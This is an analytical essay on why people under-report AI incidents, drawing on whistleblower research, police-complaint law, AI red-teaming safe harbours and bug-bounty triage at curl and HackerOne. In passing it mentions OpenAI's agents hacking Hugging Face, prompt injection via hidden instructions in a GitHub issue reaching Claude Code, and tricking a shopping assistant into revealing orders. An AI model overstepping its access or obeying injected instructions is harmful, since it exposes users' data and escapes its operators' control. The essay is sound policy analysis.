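| Chilling effect | A user with a true report stays away because the channel suspends people whose reports staff can't reproduce | Fewer mistaken penalties, or lighter ones |
| Intended deterrence | A forger gives up | Nothing, since the rule is working |
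| Retaliation | An engineer expects managers to punish a true report | Anonymity and legal protection |
| Effort | A passer-by abandons a form with 20 required fields | A shorter form |
| Futility | A user assumes that nobody will read the report | Replies and published results |
| Failure to notice the AI | A loan applicant never learns that a model scored the application | A notice that an AI system was involved |

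Retaliation differs from a chilling effect, though the two are easy to confuse because both involve fear. Youn (2013) defines a chilling effect in free speech law as an indirect effect of government action. A manager who fires an engineer for revealing a test result acts directly, and against the intended person. A channel could eliminate its own errors without making that engineer any safer. Retaliation can also produce a chilling effect, since colleagues who see the firing may keep quiet about unrelated problems.

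An operator who sees few reports can't tell from the number alone which of these causes is at work. Some harms also disappear long before anyone thinks about filing. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, describe the route into a public incident database as a funnel with six stages:

- *Detection*: the harm happens and somebody could detect it.
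- *Attribution*: somebody recognises it as a failure of an AI system.
- *Recording*: somebody makes a record, and the record survives.
- *Disclosure and reporting*: the record reaches a person who reports it.
- *Capture*: the database picks up the report.
- *Scope*: the report fits the database's definition of an incident.

Cases drop out at the attribution stage when people don't notice that an AI was involved. Those lost to fear, effort or a sense of futility mostly drop out at the reporting stage, although a frightened employee may also avoid making a record. These losses compound. If 80% of cases survived each of six stages, only 26% would reach the database, and persuading every potential reporter to file would raise that to just 33%.

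Some harms are far more likely to be recorded than others. A US chatbot's shocking output has a good chance of being included if it spreads on social media. Mengesha and colleagues contrast this with a credit-scoring model in a non-English-speaking country that penalises people from certain postcodes. No single applicant can afford to pursue the case, no journalist covers it, and the lender replaces the model before anyone has identified the pattern.

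They also estimated that when US users sought support, AI systems encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it, in about 2.4 million conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. The AI Incident Database had two matching entries for 2024 and twelve for 2025. The estimates are rough because they extend OpenAI's figures for ChatGPT to other companies' products. A single database entry can also cover many conversations. Even so, the gap is far too large for fear of a channel's penalties to explain much of it. These conversations are private, and a person in crisis may not recognise a bad answer as a product failure. Mengesha and colleagues recommend surveys and company data for harms like these.

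The same database had received 5,866 submissions, 84% of them from 123 named contributors. Most of the contributors its editors consulted find incidents by reading the news. Many of these incidents reached the database only because the person harmed had already decided to talk to a journalist or go to court.

### The decision to file

We can write a potential reporter's choice as a rule. A person files if

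B > E + p × L

where B is the benefit they expect from being heard, E is the effort of reporting, p is the probability that the channel wrongly penalises them, and L is what the penalty would cost them. B in turn depends on how likely they think it is that anyone will act.

Suppose an ordinary user has found a real flaw. Getting it fixed would be worth $60 to them, and they think there is an even chance that the company will act, so B is $30. Filling in the form costs $20 of their time, so they file if there is no penalty. But if the company suspends accounts after a rejected report, staff wrongly reject 10% of true reports, and losing the account would cost this user $150, the expected penalty is $15. The total cost rises to $35, and the user does not file. They would accept a risk of wrongful rejection of up to 6.7%, which is their $10 margin divided by the $150 loss.

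Reporting the flaw might save other customers thousands of dollars, but this user receives none of that saving, so it doesn't affect the decision to report. Canes-Wrone and Dorf argue that the same is true of speech in general, because information is a public good and a speaker who gains only a small part of its value won't risk a large penalty to provide it.

For the sender of 400 machine-written reports, by contrast, a suspension is a running cost, like the bill for the AI model. Suppose the batch costs $40 to generate and the channel pays $200 for each of the eight real flaws. The channel will almost certainly suspend the account, but a new one costs $50. The sender still makes $1,510, or $710 if the suspension comes in time to block half the rewards. The US Supreme Court makes a similar assumption about advertisers. According to *Chill*, it denies commercial speech one of its special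 protections against overly broad laws because the profit motive makes advertisers harder to silence.

A harsher penalty wouldn't solve this. It would have to cost the mass sender more than $1,560 to make the batch unprofitable. An ordinary user facing the same loss would file only if the risk of a mistaken penalty were below about 0.6%, and few triage teams are that accurate. The operator would do better to choose measures that affect the mass sender more than the ordinary user, such as a daily limit on reports that the ordinary user would never reach.

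The company could also raise B. If it replied to reports and fixed flaws often enough for the user to expect action three times in four, B would rise to $45 and the user would file despite the penalty.

For an engineer, L may be the loss of a career. A 1% chance of losing $400,000 in future earnings is an expected cost of $4,000. The employer imposes this cost, so it remains even if the channel penalises nobody.

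Few people know the true value of p, so their impressions of it matter more than the channel's actual error rate. *Online chilling effects in England and Wales* (Townend, 2014) found that more of the journalists and bloggers surveyed had changed or dropped stories over libel and privacy law than had received a legal threat. If Penney is right, many people never make this calculation. The formula is more useful for predicting which way a rule change will push people than what any one person will do.

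### What fear does to a queue

Suppose people are ready to send a channel 1,000 reports, of which 50 are legitimate. The channel's filter passes 90% of the legitimate reports and rejects 90% of the rest. Staff then receive 45 legitimate reports and 95 others, so 32% of the reports they read are legitimate.

Now suppose that fear of a penalty stops 15 of the 50 honest people from filing, while the bad senders keep filing. The filter is as accurate as before, but 31 or 32 good reports pass instead of 45. The 95 bad ones still pass, so the share of passed reports that are good falls to 25%.

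The reports seem worse to the staff, so the operator may tighten the filter. Suppose the new filter rejects 95% of bad reports but passes only 80% of good ones, and its strictness deters another five honest people. The last row of this table shows the result.

| Situation | Legitimate reports filed | Good reports passed | Bad reports passed | Good share of those passed | Share of the original 50 that staff receive |
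|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fear | 50 | 45 | 95 | 32% | 90% |
| Fear silences 15 people | 35 | 31.5 | 95 | 25% | 63% |
| Operator tightens the filter | 35 | 28 | 47.5 | 37% | 56% |
| Five more people fall silent | 30 | 24 | 47.5 | 34% | 48% |

The operator watches the share of good reports among those that staff read, which improves from 32% in the first row to 34% in the last. But in the last row, fewer than half of the people with something true to report submit it to the channel.

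Fear also makes the filter seem safer. If everyone files, the filter wrongly rejects five legitimate reports. It wrongly rejects three or four when 15 people stay silent, because it receives fewer legitimate reports.

The result would differ if the penalty also deterred bad senders. To keep the share of good reports at 32% after losing 30% of the honest reporters, the penalty would have to remove 30% of the bad reports too, or 285 of the 950. Staff would have less to read but would still lose 13 or 14 good reports. To raise the share, the penalty would have to deter bad senders more than honest ones. The examples of the ordinary user and the mass sender suggest that it often deters honest ones more.

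### Why nobody can audit the missing reports

An operator can check a filter's mistakes because the rejected reports still exist. If fear deters no one, the filter in the example rejects 860 reports, five of them legitimate. A second reviewer can reread a random sample and count the errors, but a sample of 200 would take about 67 hours at 20 minutes per report. It would contain about one wrongly rejected report on average, and 27% of the time it would contain none. The operator can also plant reports known to be true and count how many of them staff reject, or invite senders to appeal.

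Researchers can't sample reports that were never filed. *Chill* notes that nobody can measure the speech that a government action prevented, so judges rely on intuition and often disagree. Kendrick adds that remedies have the same problem, because anyone proposing one has to predict how people would behave under a rule that doesn't yet exist. Kendrick accepts that chilling is real but doubts that the evidence can ever be precise enough to justify one legal rule over another.

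An operator can indirectly estimate the total number of incidents, including unreported ones, using capture–recapture, a method from epidemiology that compares two incomplete lists of the same events. If one channel records 40 incidents, another records 30, and 12 appear on both, the estimated total is 40 × 30 ÷ 12, or 100. The method assumes that appearing on one list doesn't make an incident more likely to appear on the other. That assumption fails when people are afraid to report, because confident people may report to both channels and frightened people to neither. This makes the overlap too large and the estimate too low when the operator most needs it.

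An operator could instead remove the penalty for a random half of users and compare the number of legitimate reports from each half. In the 1,000-report example, about 25 legitimate reports would come from the users without a penalty and 17 or 18 from the others. A gap that size would often arise by chance, so the operator would need several more batches to be confident that fear was the cause. Even then, the operator would know roughly how many reports were missing, but not whether one of them described a chatbot that had mistaken a wish to die for tiredness.

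## Evidence on what silences honest reporters

Researchers have to study silence indirectly. Some simulate a workplace in a laboratory, where they know about all the wrongdoing and can see who doesn't report it. Others check whether reports increase after a law or benefit changes. These methods have produced good evidence about fear of employers. There is much less evidence about fear of a reporting channel's own penalties, and it comes mainly from court rulings and records of complaints against police.

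### A laboratory test of protection

Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider (2018), in *Whistleblower Protection*, ran six versions of a workplace game with 600 people, nearly all of them students at the University of Hamburg. Each person played only one version, for 30 rounds. A round had four players and went as follows:

1. An employer chose whether to break a rule. Breaking it earned 50 points but harmed a bystander, who had no decisions to make.
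2. An employee decided whether to file a report, both for the case in which the employer had broken the rule and for the case in which they hadn't.
3. A prosecutor, who saw only whether there was a report, decided whether to pay for an investigation. If it uncovered wrongdoing, the employer paid a fine of 60 points.
4. The employer decided whether to dismiss the employee, who would then lose a wage of 40 points.

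About half of the employees were productive, and the employer lost 10 points by replacing one of them. The rest were unproductive, so the employer gained by replacing them whether or not they reported anything. The versions differed mainly in what an employee had to do to be protected from dismissal. In the table, the first figure in each pair is for unproductive employees and the second is for productive ones.

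| Who gets protection | Reported real wrongdoing | Reported when nothing was wrong | Reports that prosecutors investigated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 76% / 64% | 23% / 14% | 93% |
| Anyone who reports | 97% / 89% | 81% / 38% | 65% |
| Anyone whose report leads to an investigation | 90% / 81% | 72% / 27% | 79% |
| Only those whose report an investigation confirms | 92% / 80% | 19% / 5% | 79% |
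| As above, but investigations miss 30% of wrongdoing | 86% / 76% | 22% / 17% | 73% |

Employees had good reason to fear reporting. Without protection, employers dismissed 30% of the productive employees who reported but only 1% of those who did not report, even though dismissing a productive employee cost the employer money. Protecting everyone who reported raised honest reporting by 21 percentage points among unproductive employees and 25 among productive ones.

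It also led to many more false reports. Unproductive employees almost always lost their jobs unless they had protection, so a false report was their only way to keep the wage. Productive employees had much less to gain, yet 10 of the 44 whose employer had done nothing wrong filed a false report every time. These ten were more risk-averse than the 16 who never filed one, and may have wanted protection against dismissal even though it was very unlikely.

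An investigation left prosecutors 10 points better off if the employer was guilty and 20 points worse off if not, so investigating was worthwhile only if more than two-thirds of reports were true. The share of true reports was 71% without protection and 58% when everyone who reported was protected. Prosecutors noticed the difference, and with that protection in place, the share of reports they investigated fell from 73% in the first ten of the 30 rounds to 57% in the last ten.

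Multiplying the table's columns gives the share of observed wrongdoing that was reported and then investigated by a prosecutor. Without protection, that share was 71% for wrongdoing seen by unproductive employees and 60% for wrongdoing seen by productive ones. When everyone who reported was protected, it fell to 63% and 58%. More people told the truth with protection, but prosecutors investigated no more of the wrongdoing, and employers broke the rule at least as often as before.

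Protecting only people whose reports proved true avoided most of these false reports with little loss of true ones. Mechtenberg and colleagues don't recommend it as a policy, because investigations in their experiment took no time, while real ones may take years. They cite a German nurse, Brigitte Heinisch, who correctly reported her employer but lost in several German courts before the European Court of Human Rights found in her favour.

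The version with faulty investigations comes closest to testing fear of a channel's mistakes. Honest employees knew that an investigation might wrongly fail to confirm their report and leave them without protection. Their reporting fell by 6 and 4 percentage points, differences small enough to have arisen by chance. But employees whose reports were wrongly rejected only lost protection, and were not suspended or fined for filing them.

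The stakes were also small. A wage of 40 points was worth €2.67, and only three of the 30 rounds counted towards the final payment. The 81% rate of false reports is a poor guide to a public AI portal, since most of its users don't get job protection for reporting. It is more relevant to AI company employees who expect to lose their jobs.

### What employers do to people who report

Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2020) tested the same fear in real workplaces, using large increases in unemployment benefits, which make losing a job less costly but don't change the rules for filing a complaint. After an increase, employees filed more workplace safety complaints with the regulator. The regulator also found more violations and imposed more penalties, so the extra complaints weren't all baseless.

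The effect was concentrated in companies with weak employee relations, internal controls and monitoring, where retaliation is more likely. This strongly suggests that fear of retaliation had kept some employees quiet. Other things can change at the same time as benefits, so this comparison isolates the effect of benefits less well than an experiment like the Hamburg one would, but the employees were risking real jobs.

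How much reporters risk is less clear. Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2021), in *Cash-for-information whistleblower programs*, followed people who had sued under the False Claims Act, a US law that lets private citizens sue companies for defrauding the government and keep part of any money recovered. In their lawsuits, more than a third of employee whistleblowers said their employer had fired them. About 16% described harassment, 10% threats and 6% demotion. Only 21% of cases involved no retaliation.

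The long-term losses were smaller than these figures might suggest. Dey and colleagues compared whistleblowers with coworkers of the same gender and similar age and position. One, five and ten years after filing, the whistleblowers' estimated annual income was 7.3% to 8.6% lower, or about $5,500 to $6,500. Among 89 whistleblowers whose careers they traced on a professional networking site, the average person found a new job within about a year, and 52% found one at least as good as their last.

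An earlier study of only 17 employee whistleblowers found worse outcomes. As Dey and colleagues recount, 82% of them had lost their jobs, resigned under pressure or seen their responsibilities change significantly.

The income figures have a serious weakness, however, because Dey and colleagues estimated each person's income from the median for their neighbourhood. A whistleblower whose pay halved but who stayed in the same house would show no loss. The sample also includes only people who sued. Those who expected the worst retaliation may have kept quiet, so we can't tell from this sample what would have happened to them.

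The average False Claims Act whistleblower could expect a reward of about $140,000, which would cover more than 20 years of losses at $6,500 a year. An engineer who reports an AI incident to California's portal gets no such reward and would bear the whole loss.

Companies may also misread a lack of internal reports. Stubben and Welch (2020), in *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, examined nearly two million internal reports from about a thousand US public companies. Companies whose employees used the internal system more had fewer lawsuits and paid less to settle them over the next three years. The study doesn't measure fear, and well-run companies may both attract more reports and get into less trouble. Still, the findings are a reason not to treat a low number of reports as proof that a company has few problems.

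### Whether rewards attract false claims

Paying people who report can offset the harm they suffer from retaliation, but critics argue that rewards also attract false claims. Dey and colleagues tested this using three appeals court rulings, in 1994, 2002 and 2007, that made False Claims Act suits more lucrative in some parts of the United States. They compared courts in those regions with courts elsewhere, using 5,138 lawsuits filed between 1994 and 2012.

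Courts affected by the rulings received 6.9% more lawsuits. The share that the Department of Justice chose to join rose by 3.2%, and the share that ended in a settlement rose by 3%. If 30 of every 100 suits had settled before and every additional suit had been meritless, the settlement share would have fallen to about 28%. Because it rose instead, Dey and colleagues concluded that larger rewards hadn't mainly attracted meritless claims.

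But the rulings may have affected settlements in other ways. After the 1994 ruling, the government could veto a settlement only if it had joined the case. Dey and colleagues acknowledge that this gave officials a reason to join more cases, whatever their quality. About 2,500 suits from the period were missing from the data because they remained sealed.

The additional suits may have been no worse than the rest, but most suits failed. Fewer than 30% ended in a settlement, which Dey and colleagues take as a sign that most lacked merit or strong enough evidence. The settlement rate is a measure of invalid reports and doesn't show whether they were made in bad faith.

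Nyreröd and Spagnolo (2021), in *A Fresh Look at Whistleblower Rewards*, reviewed the US programmes and judged the worry about meritless claims overstated. Their earlier survey, Spagnolo and Nyreröd (2019), in *Financial Incentives for Whistleblowers*, gives some of the reasons. In US healthcare, where the False Claims Act offers rewards, employees uncovered 41% of fraud cases, compared with 14% in other industries. Spagnolo and Nyreröd estimated that each claim cost the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, $2,263 in whistleblower office staff and brought in an average of $60,498 in sanctions. At the US tax authority, the figures were $590 and $30,664.

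These sums leave out the cost of the investigators who did most of the work after a claim arrived. They are also averages, so a few very large cases could pay for thousands of worthless claims. Spagnolo and Nyreröd point out that the programmes would still cover their administrative costs even if the agencies could have recovered 90% of the money without whistleblowers. But an AI incident database collects no fines, so a true report brings in no money to pay for reading the false ones.

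Courts rarely conclude that a claim was malicious. JD Supra's *False Narratives Around False Whistleblower Reporting*, an article by a law firm that represents whistleblowers, reports that judges found 43 of 15,964 False Claims Act suits, or 0.27%, to be harassment. That is a minimum, because many bad-faith suits probably end without anyone asking a judge to rule on them. The article also describes a person who sent the Securities and Exchange Commission more than 1,600 applications for rewards, none of them related to the cases they cited. The commission barred that person in 2022.

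The experiment and the lawsuits involved different incentives, which may explain why their results seem to conflict on whether incentives produce false reports. The Hamburg employees gained protection simply by reporting. A False Claims Act whistleblower gets money only if the government recovers some, much like the version of the experiment that protected only people whose reports proved true. The Act also bars claims that copy an earlier lawsuit or repeat public information. Benefits that depend on a report being true seem to attract far fewer false reports than benefits given for any report.

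In theory, an operator might need both rewards and penalties. In the model that Buccirossi, Immordino and Spagnolo present in *Whistleblower Rewards, False Reports, and Corporate Fraud* (2017), severe retaliation warrants both larger rewards and tougher sanctions against fraudulent reports. The approach also requires a legal system that makes few mistakes. Triage staff with 20 minutes per report are unlikely to be that accurate.

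### Penalties for false complaints about police

In 1995, California made it a crime to file a complaint against a police officer while knowing it was false. The law, section 148.6(a) of the state's Penal Code, also required complainants to sign a warning. The California Attorney General's *Changes in the Law Regarding California Penal Code Section 148.6* (2026) reproduces the warning, which stated that complainants could be prosecuted on a misdemeanour charge and asked them to confirm that they had read and understood this.

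The law covered only deliberate lies, so its wording did not threaten honest complainants. The California Supreme Court upheld it in *People v. Stanistreet* (2002), but federal courts, according to Mondaq, treated it as an unconstitutional restriction based on the content of speech. That objection concerns which statements the state singles out for punishment, so it doesn't depend on whether the law has deterred anyone from complaining.

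Los Angeles stopped using the warning under a consent decree, a court-enforced settlement. Legal Newsline reports that the city did not bring the warning back after the decree expired in 2013. The police officers' union sued in 2017 to make the city use it again and won in the lower courts, which followed the 2002 ruling.

On 10 November 2025 the California Supreme Court reversed that result by six votes to one in *Los Angeles Police Protective League v. City of Los Angeles*. It struck down both the crime and the warning but didn't formally overrule its earlier decision (Ettinger, 2025, *6-1 Supreme Court strikes down statute that could inhibit complaints*). The court accepted that lawmakers had a "legitimate and significant interest" (GMSR, *California Supreme Court Watch*) but found that the law violated free speech rights.

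In the ruling, quoted by LAist, the majority reasoned that the warning had "the potential to deter" people from making truthful complaints, or at least complaints they didn't know to be false. This is Schauer's argument applied to a signed form, and it plausibly describes how a nervous person would react. The ruling settles what California may do, but it doesn't establish how many people the warning deterred.

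Researchers could estimate the warning's effect on complaints by studying Los Angeles, which dropped the warning years before the 2025 ruling. They could compare complaints there before and after the change with those in Californian cities that kept the warning. They would need to allow for other changes, such as the spread of body cameras, and check whether any additional complaints were well founded.

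Figures from Chicago don't isolate the effect of fear either. From 2004, civilians who complained about a police officer had to sign an affidavit, a sworn statement that exposes the signer to prosecution for perjury if they lie. An Illinois law, HB 3653, later ended the requirement, according to the Chicago Justice Project's *Affidavit Overrule in CPD Disciplinary Investigations*.

The Chicago Reporter found that investigators marked more than 10,000 (58%) of the 17,700 complaints filed between 2011 and 2014 "no affidavit" and did not open a case. The city's inspector general later examined complaints from 2017 and 2018. Of the 3,678 that reached the final stage of investigation, investigators closed 2,290 (62%) for lack of an affidavit, according to Fox 32 Chicago's *Chicago inspector general*.

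All these people had already decided to complain, so the requirement for a signed statement clearly lost the city many reports. But the figures don't show why people didn't sign. Some may have feared prosecution for perjury or wanted to avoid giving sworn evidence while they were suing the city. Others may have found the process too much trouble, moved, or known that their complaint was false. Separating these reasons would require figures from before 2004 or from a similar city without the rule. The records also leave out anyone who heard about the affidavit and never complained.

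Investigators could ask for an override, which let them continue without a signed affidavit if they had objective evidence such as video, emergency call recordings or location data. The Chicago Office of Inspector General's *OIG Evaluation of the Use of the Affidavit Override in Disciplinary Investigations* (2023) found that investigations with an override upheld allegations more often than those with a signed affidavit. This shows that a missing signature is a poor reason to reject a complaint backed by good evidence. It doesn't prove that unsigned complaints were generally more accurate, because investigators needed strong evidence to get an override.

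An AI channel could apply that finding without copying the rest of Chicago's system. A sworn statement adds little if a user supplies a chat transcript that the company can match to its own logs. It would be more useful when staff have only the sender's word, but that may be when an engineer with a confidential test log is least willing to sign one.

### Fear of being watched

A channel may frighten people without threatening to punish them. Penney argues that people conform when they feel observed. In June 2013, newspapers began revealing mass surveillance of internet users, using documents from Edward Snowden, a former US intelligence contractor. Penney's *Chilling Effects* (2016) compares monthly page views of 48 Wikipedia articles before and after the disclosures, over a 32-month period. The articles covered subjects related to terrorism, and Penney chose them using a list of keywords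 that the US Department of Homeland Security had used to monitor social media.

Views fell by about a fifth, and their upward trend reversed. Traffic to a comparison group of articles about US security agencies fell much less. One would expect this pattern if readers had begun to worry about who could see them looking up "car bomb".

The main difficulty is that many other things affect Wikipedia traffic. Wars and attacks can send many readers to an article for a few weeks, and the months before June 2013 included fighting in Gaza and the Boston Marathon bombing. When interest in such events fades, the drop in traffic can look like an effect of fear. Penney repeated the analysis without the article on Hamas, which had an exceptional peak, and still found a drop. The page counts also left out visits to Wikipedia's mobile site while readers were moving to phones. That could explain some of the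 decline, but not why sensitive articles lost more readers than others, unless their readers switched to phones faster.

The fall in page views can't be converted into a rate of lost reports, because readers lose very little by skipping an encyclopaedia article, whereas someone who has seen a dangerous failure may feel obliged to report it despite being nervous. The fall is better evidence that publicity about surveillance changes people's behaviour even when nobody has threatened them.

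### Researchers and employees in AI

Outside researchers who test AI systems depend on accounts that the developers can close. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) argued that companies' rules against misuse also discourage honest testing. To find out whether a chatbot will give instructions for a weapon, for instance, a researcher has to ask for them, which the terms of service may forbid. Some researchers feared losing their accounts or being sued if they did such work or published the results.

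Around the start of 2024, artist Reid Southen published images showing that Midjourney, an AI image generator, could produce close copies of film scenes. Midjourney banned his account, then banned another that he had opened to continue the work. His case shows that the risk of being banned was real, but because he went on publishing, it does not show how many people that risk silenced.

Longpre and colleagues proposed a *safe harbour*, a company's promise not to punish good-faith research that follows published rules. The legal part would protect researchers from lawsuits, and the technical part would protect their accounts from suspension or give them a fair way to appeal. A larger group including Longpre repeated the call in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), as part of a proposal for companies to run disclosure programmes covering many kinds of AI flaw.

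A safe harbour would help most when the company and the researcher agree that the researcher followed the rules, but in the Cathedral dispute they disagreed about this. A developer's promise of safe harbour also doesn't bind other companies or public prosecutors, and it doesn't help the developer's own staff, who face different risks.

In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind said in an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, that some of them feared retaliation. Several signed anonymously. The letter is first-hand testimony, but its signatories were self-selected, so it can't show how common the fear was among their colleagues.

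The dismissal of three OpenAI safety researchers in 2026 gave other employees a more recent reason to worry. On 2 October, *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (Tech Times UK, 2026) reported that an internal investigation had found that the three mishandled sensitive information, some of which may have gone to an outside AI safety organisation. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) reported that, a week later, OpenAI publicly called the matter a "breach of trust" and said the researchers had violated clear policies. The company insisted that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

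The researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, disputed this. Korbak said OpenAI told him it had fired him for how he communicated with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. OpenAI had brought METR in to investigate its agents' hack of Hugging Face, and Korbak said talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on ways to keep advanced AI systems open to monitoring, and the researchers' letter said he had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. He believed OpenAI had fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

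Outsiders cannot check either account, because OpenAI has not said publicly what information the researchers shared or which policies they broke. The company could have had an ordinary reason to dismiss them if they disclosed secrets that METR did not need, but the dismissals would look much more like retaliation if they shared only what METR's investigation required.

Colleagues have to judge the risk without knowing which is true. The researchers wrote that they feared the communications about their dismissals had chilled a culture in which staff spoke freely and disagreed openly about safety, though this was a prediction rather than a measured effect. Still, an employee who knows only that somebody lost a job after speaking to an authorised investigator can't tell what is permitted, and may decide to say less than the rules allow.

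### Fear of retaliation compared with fear of penalties

None of these studies measured reports to an AI incident channel. The table ranks them by how well each study separates one fear from other reasons for silence.

| Evidence | Fear it concerns | How well it isolates that fear |
|---|---|---|
| Hamburg experiment, versions with and without protection | Dismissal | Very well, but with small stakes |
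| Unemployment benefits and safety complaints | Losing a job | Well, and in real workplaces |
| Hamburg experiment, faulty investigations | Wrongful rejection of a true report | Very well, but the effect was small and uncertain |
| Wikipedia traffic after the Snowden disclosures | Observation | Partly, since news and mobile use also changed |
| Chicago's unsigned complaints | Prosecution for perjury | Poorly, since it is mixed with effort and other reasons |
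| California's signed warning | Prosecution for a false complaint | Not at all, since the ruling rests on reasoning about potential deterrence |
| Accounts from AI researchers and employees | Lawsuits, account bans and dismissal | Not at all, though they show what people fear |

Studies using two very different methods both found that reducing the harm from retaliation brings in more true reports. This evidence includes no comparable finding on penalties that a channel imposes. The effect of such penalties could be large, which would be consistent with Chicago's figures, or fairly small, as the experiment with faulty investigations tentatively suggests.

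The fear of being penalized for an invalid report can't always be separated from the fear of retaliation. When a researcher reports a flaw through a developer's own form, the company that judges the report also controls the researcher's account. If the company suspends the account, outsiders can't tell whether it is penalizing a report that staff thought invalid or retaliating for one that embarrassed it. Sending the report to an independent coordinator separates the two risks, as long as the coordinator doesn't pass on the researcher's name.

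For employees, the evidence favours putting protection from the employer first. But most members of the public, like the woman whose health chatbot misread an idiom, don't work for the company they would be reporting, so studies of dismissal are little help in explaining what might stop them. The closest figures are from Chicago, and they show that thousands of members of the public began a complaint and never signed it, but not why.

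## Bug bounty triage and the effect of paying for reports

Bug bounty programmes have spent years sorting reports from strangers, some of whom will lie for money. Before paying, their staff check that the flaw exists, that it matters and that nobody else reported it first. They mostly don't try to judge the reporter's sincerity. An invented flaw earns nothing unless staff make a mistake, but it still takes up their time.

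### One report through triage

Take the hostile rival's report, which demonstrates how to trick a company's AI shopping assistant into revealing customers' orders. In a typical programme it would go through seven steps:

1. *Scope*: staff check that the programme covers the assistant and this kind of attack. GitHub, which hosts software projects, publishes a list of ineligible findings and closes reports about them as "Not Applicable".
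2. *Duplicates*: staff search for earlier reports of the same flaw, because programmes usually pay only the first person to report it.
3. *Reproduction*: staff follow the rival's steps on a test account and see whether the assistant reveals another test account's orders.
4. *Severity*: staff rate the flaw themselves, whatever the rival called it. According to Elastic's *Agents vs. agents*, the search software company asks who could realistically carry out the attack, whether that person already has equivalent access, and whether the attack needs unusual settings.
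5. *Closing label*: staff accept the report or close it as a duplicate, as not applicable, as spam or as "informative", which acknowledges the report but pays nothing.
6. *Payment*: the company pays according to severity.
7. *Appeal*: the sender can object. Lee (2026), in *Navigating the AI Wave*, explains that on HackerOne a comment from the sender returns an automatically closed report to a human reviewer.

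The rival does well here because none of these steps depends on motive, but a true report can fail at any of them. GitHub's scope rules generally exclude cases where hidden instructions reach an AI tool through content the user chose to give it, on the grounds that the user decided to trust that content. The attack on Claude Code described earlier used instructions hidden in a GitHub issue. Anthropic patched its product, but GitHub might close a similar report about one of its own AI tools.

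Appeals can also be slow. In February 2026 a researcher asked MITRE to overrule the maintainers of the data transfer tool curl, who had classed a flaw as an ordinary bug. MITRE asked the maintainers for the same explanation three times before siding with them in June.

### Why a working demonstration is a good filter

Of the seven steps, reproduction best separates true claims from false ones. Someone who finds a software flaw has usually made the program misbehave, so they already have most of a demonstration, whereas a liar would have to make sound software fail. Staff can run the demonstration instead of judging the prose, which matters more now that AI models write convincing reports. *From Reviewers' Lens* (2025), a study of why programmes reject reports, concluded that reviewers can no longer rely on surface cues and must verify the evidence.

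*Copilot or Culprit?* (2026), a study of open-source bug reports, found that reports were more often valid when people had used AI to reproduce and diagnose the problem. Careful people may be more likely both to reproduce a flaw and to be right about it, so reproducing it may not explain the whole difference. In May 2026 GitHub began requiring a working demonstration. It now treats a report as incomplete if it says a flaw "could lead to" harm without showing that it does.

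Requiring a demonstration can exclude reports of real flaws. *Ulysses* (2026), which presents software for generating missing demonstrations, estimates that about half of a sample of published security advisories lacked one. A strict rule could have excluded many of these flaws, although some of the original reporters may have supplied a demonstration privately. Sometimes a demonstration would also require an attack. The security company GitGuardian reported leaked private keys, and triage staff closed the reports as "informative" because GitGuardian had not shown that the keys could be exploited. Showing that would have meant breaking into somebody's systems.

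Demonstrating a problem also doesn't prove that it matters. In November 2026 Anthropic's OSS Scanner sent curl 45 machine-written vulnerability reports, each with a way to reproduce the problem. The maintainers found that 41 described real problems, but only five of these were vulnerabilities, according to Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner*. The other 36 real problems were ordinary bugs, most of which no user was likely to encounter.

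### What happened when curl stopped paying

Daniel Stenberg, who founded and still leads curl, started its bounty programme on HackerOne in April 2019. By January 2026 the programme had paid more than $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities. For most of that time, over 15% of reports described a real vulnerability. In 2025 the share fell below 5%, as the project received many AI-written reports of imaginary flaws. Three or four of the security team's seven members spent between half an hour and three hours each on every report.

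The project stopped paying for reports on 31 January 2026 and moved reporting to GitHub. It received far fewer reports in February. GitHub's reporting system worked poorly for the maintainers (for instance, it emailed the full text of confidential reports), so they returned to HackerOne on 1 March without restoring the rewards. Stenberg's *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) describes what happened next.

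| Period | Payment | Reports went to | Share confirmed | Volume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019–2024 | Yes | HackerOne | Mostly over 15% | Less than half the 2025 rate |
| 2025 | Yes | HackerOne | Under 5% | More than double earlier years |
| February 2026 | No | GitHub | No figure | Fell sharply |
| March–April 2026 | No | HackerOne | 15–16% | About double the 2025 rate |

The recovery in the confirmed share did not reduce the work. For every 100 reports that arrived in 2025, about 200 arrived in the same length of time in spring 2026. Confirmed vulnerabilities rose from fewer than 5 to about 31, and other reports rose from just over 95 to about 169. Many of the other reports were useful. About 43% of reports in 2026 described an ordinary bug, compared with 19% of the 415 curl had received by the start of 2024.

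By summer more than one report arrived each day, and the maintainers closed the channel for all of July. Stenberg wrote in August that the break had been a great relief and that the maintainers had received only one vulnerability report, by private email, which they ignored. It was too early to know whether attackers had gained anything. In September a researcher at Anthropic reported one of the worst curl flaws in years, and the team confirmed it within hours. If the researcher had found it in early July, the report would have waited a month. Since 26 October, curl has asked people to report less serious vulnerabilities in public so outsiders can help assess and fix them.

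### Whether payment caused the junk

Stenberg suspected that money explained much of the junk, and the dates seem to fit. But AI tools were improving in the same months. Lee dates the start of AI-driven volume on HackerOne to February 2026, just after curl stopped paying. Maintainers of more than twenty other projects, including Firefox, Git and Python, told Stenberg in an informal poll that they too were receiving more reports of higher quality. *Copilot or Culprit?* cites a March interview with the Linux kernel maintainer Greg Kroah-Hartman under a headline saying that AI bug reports had gone "from junk to legit overnight". These projects are unlikely to have all changed their payment rules in the same few weeks, so better tools probably explain much of curl's recovery.

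The two changes of channel make the February reports hard to interpret. Reports may have dropped because payments had ended or because senders hadn't found the new address. Comparing HackerOne reports from 2025 with those from March 2026 onward avoids that problem, but it doesn't separate the effect of ending payments from the effect of improvements in AI.

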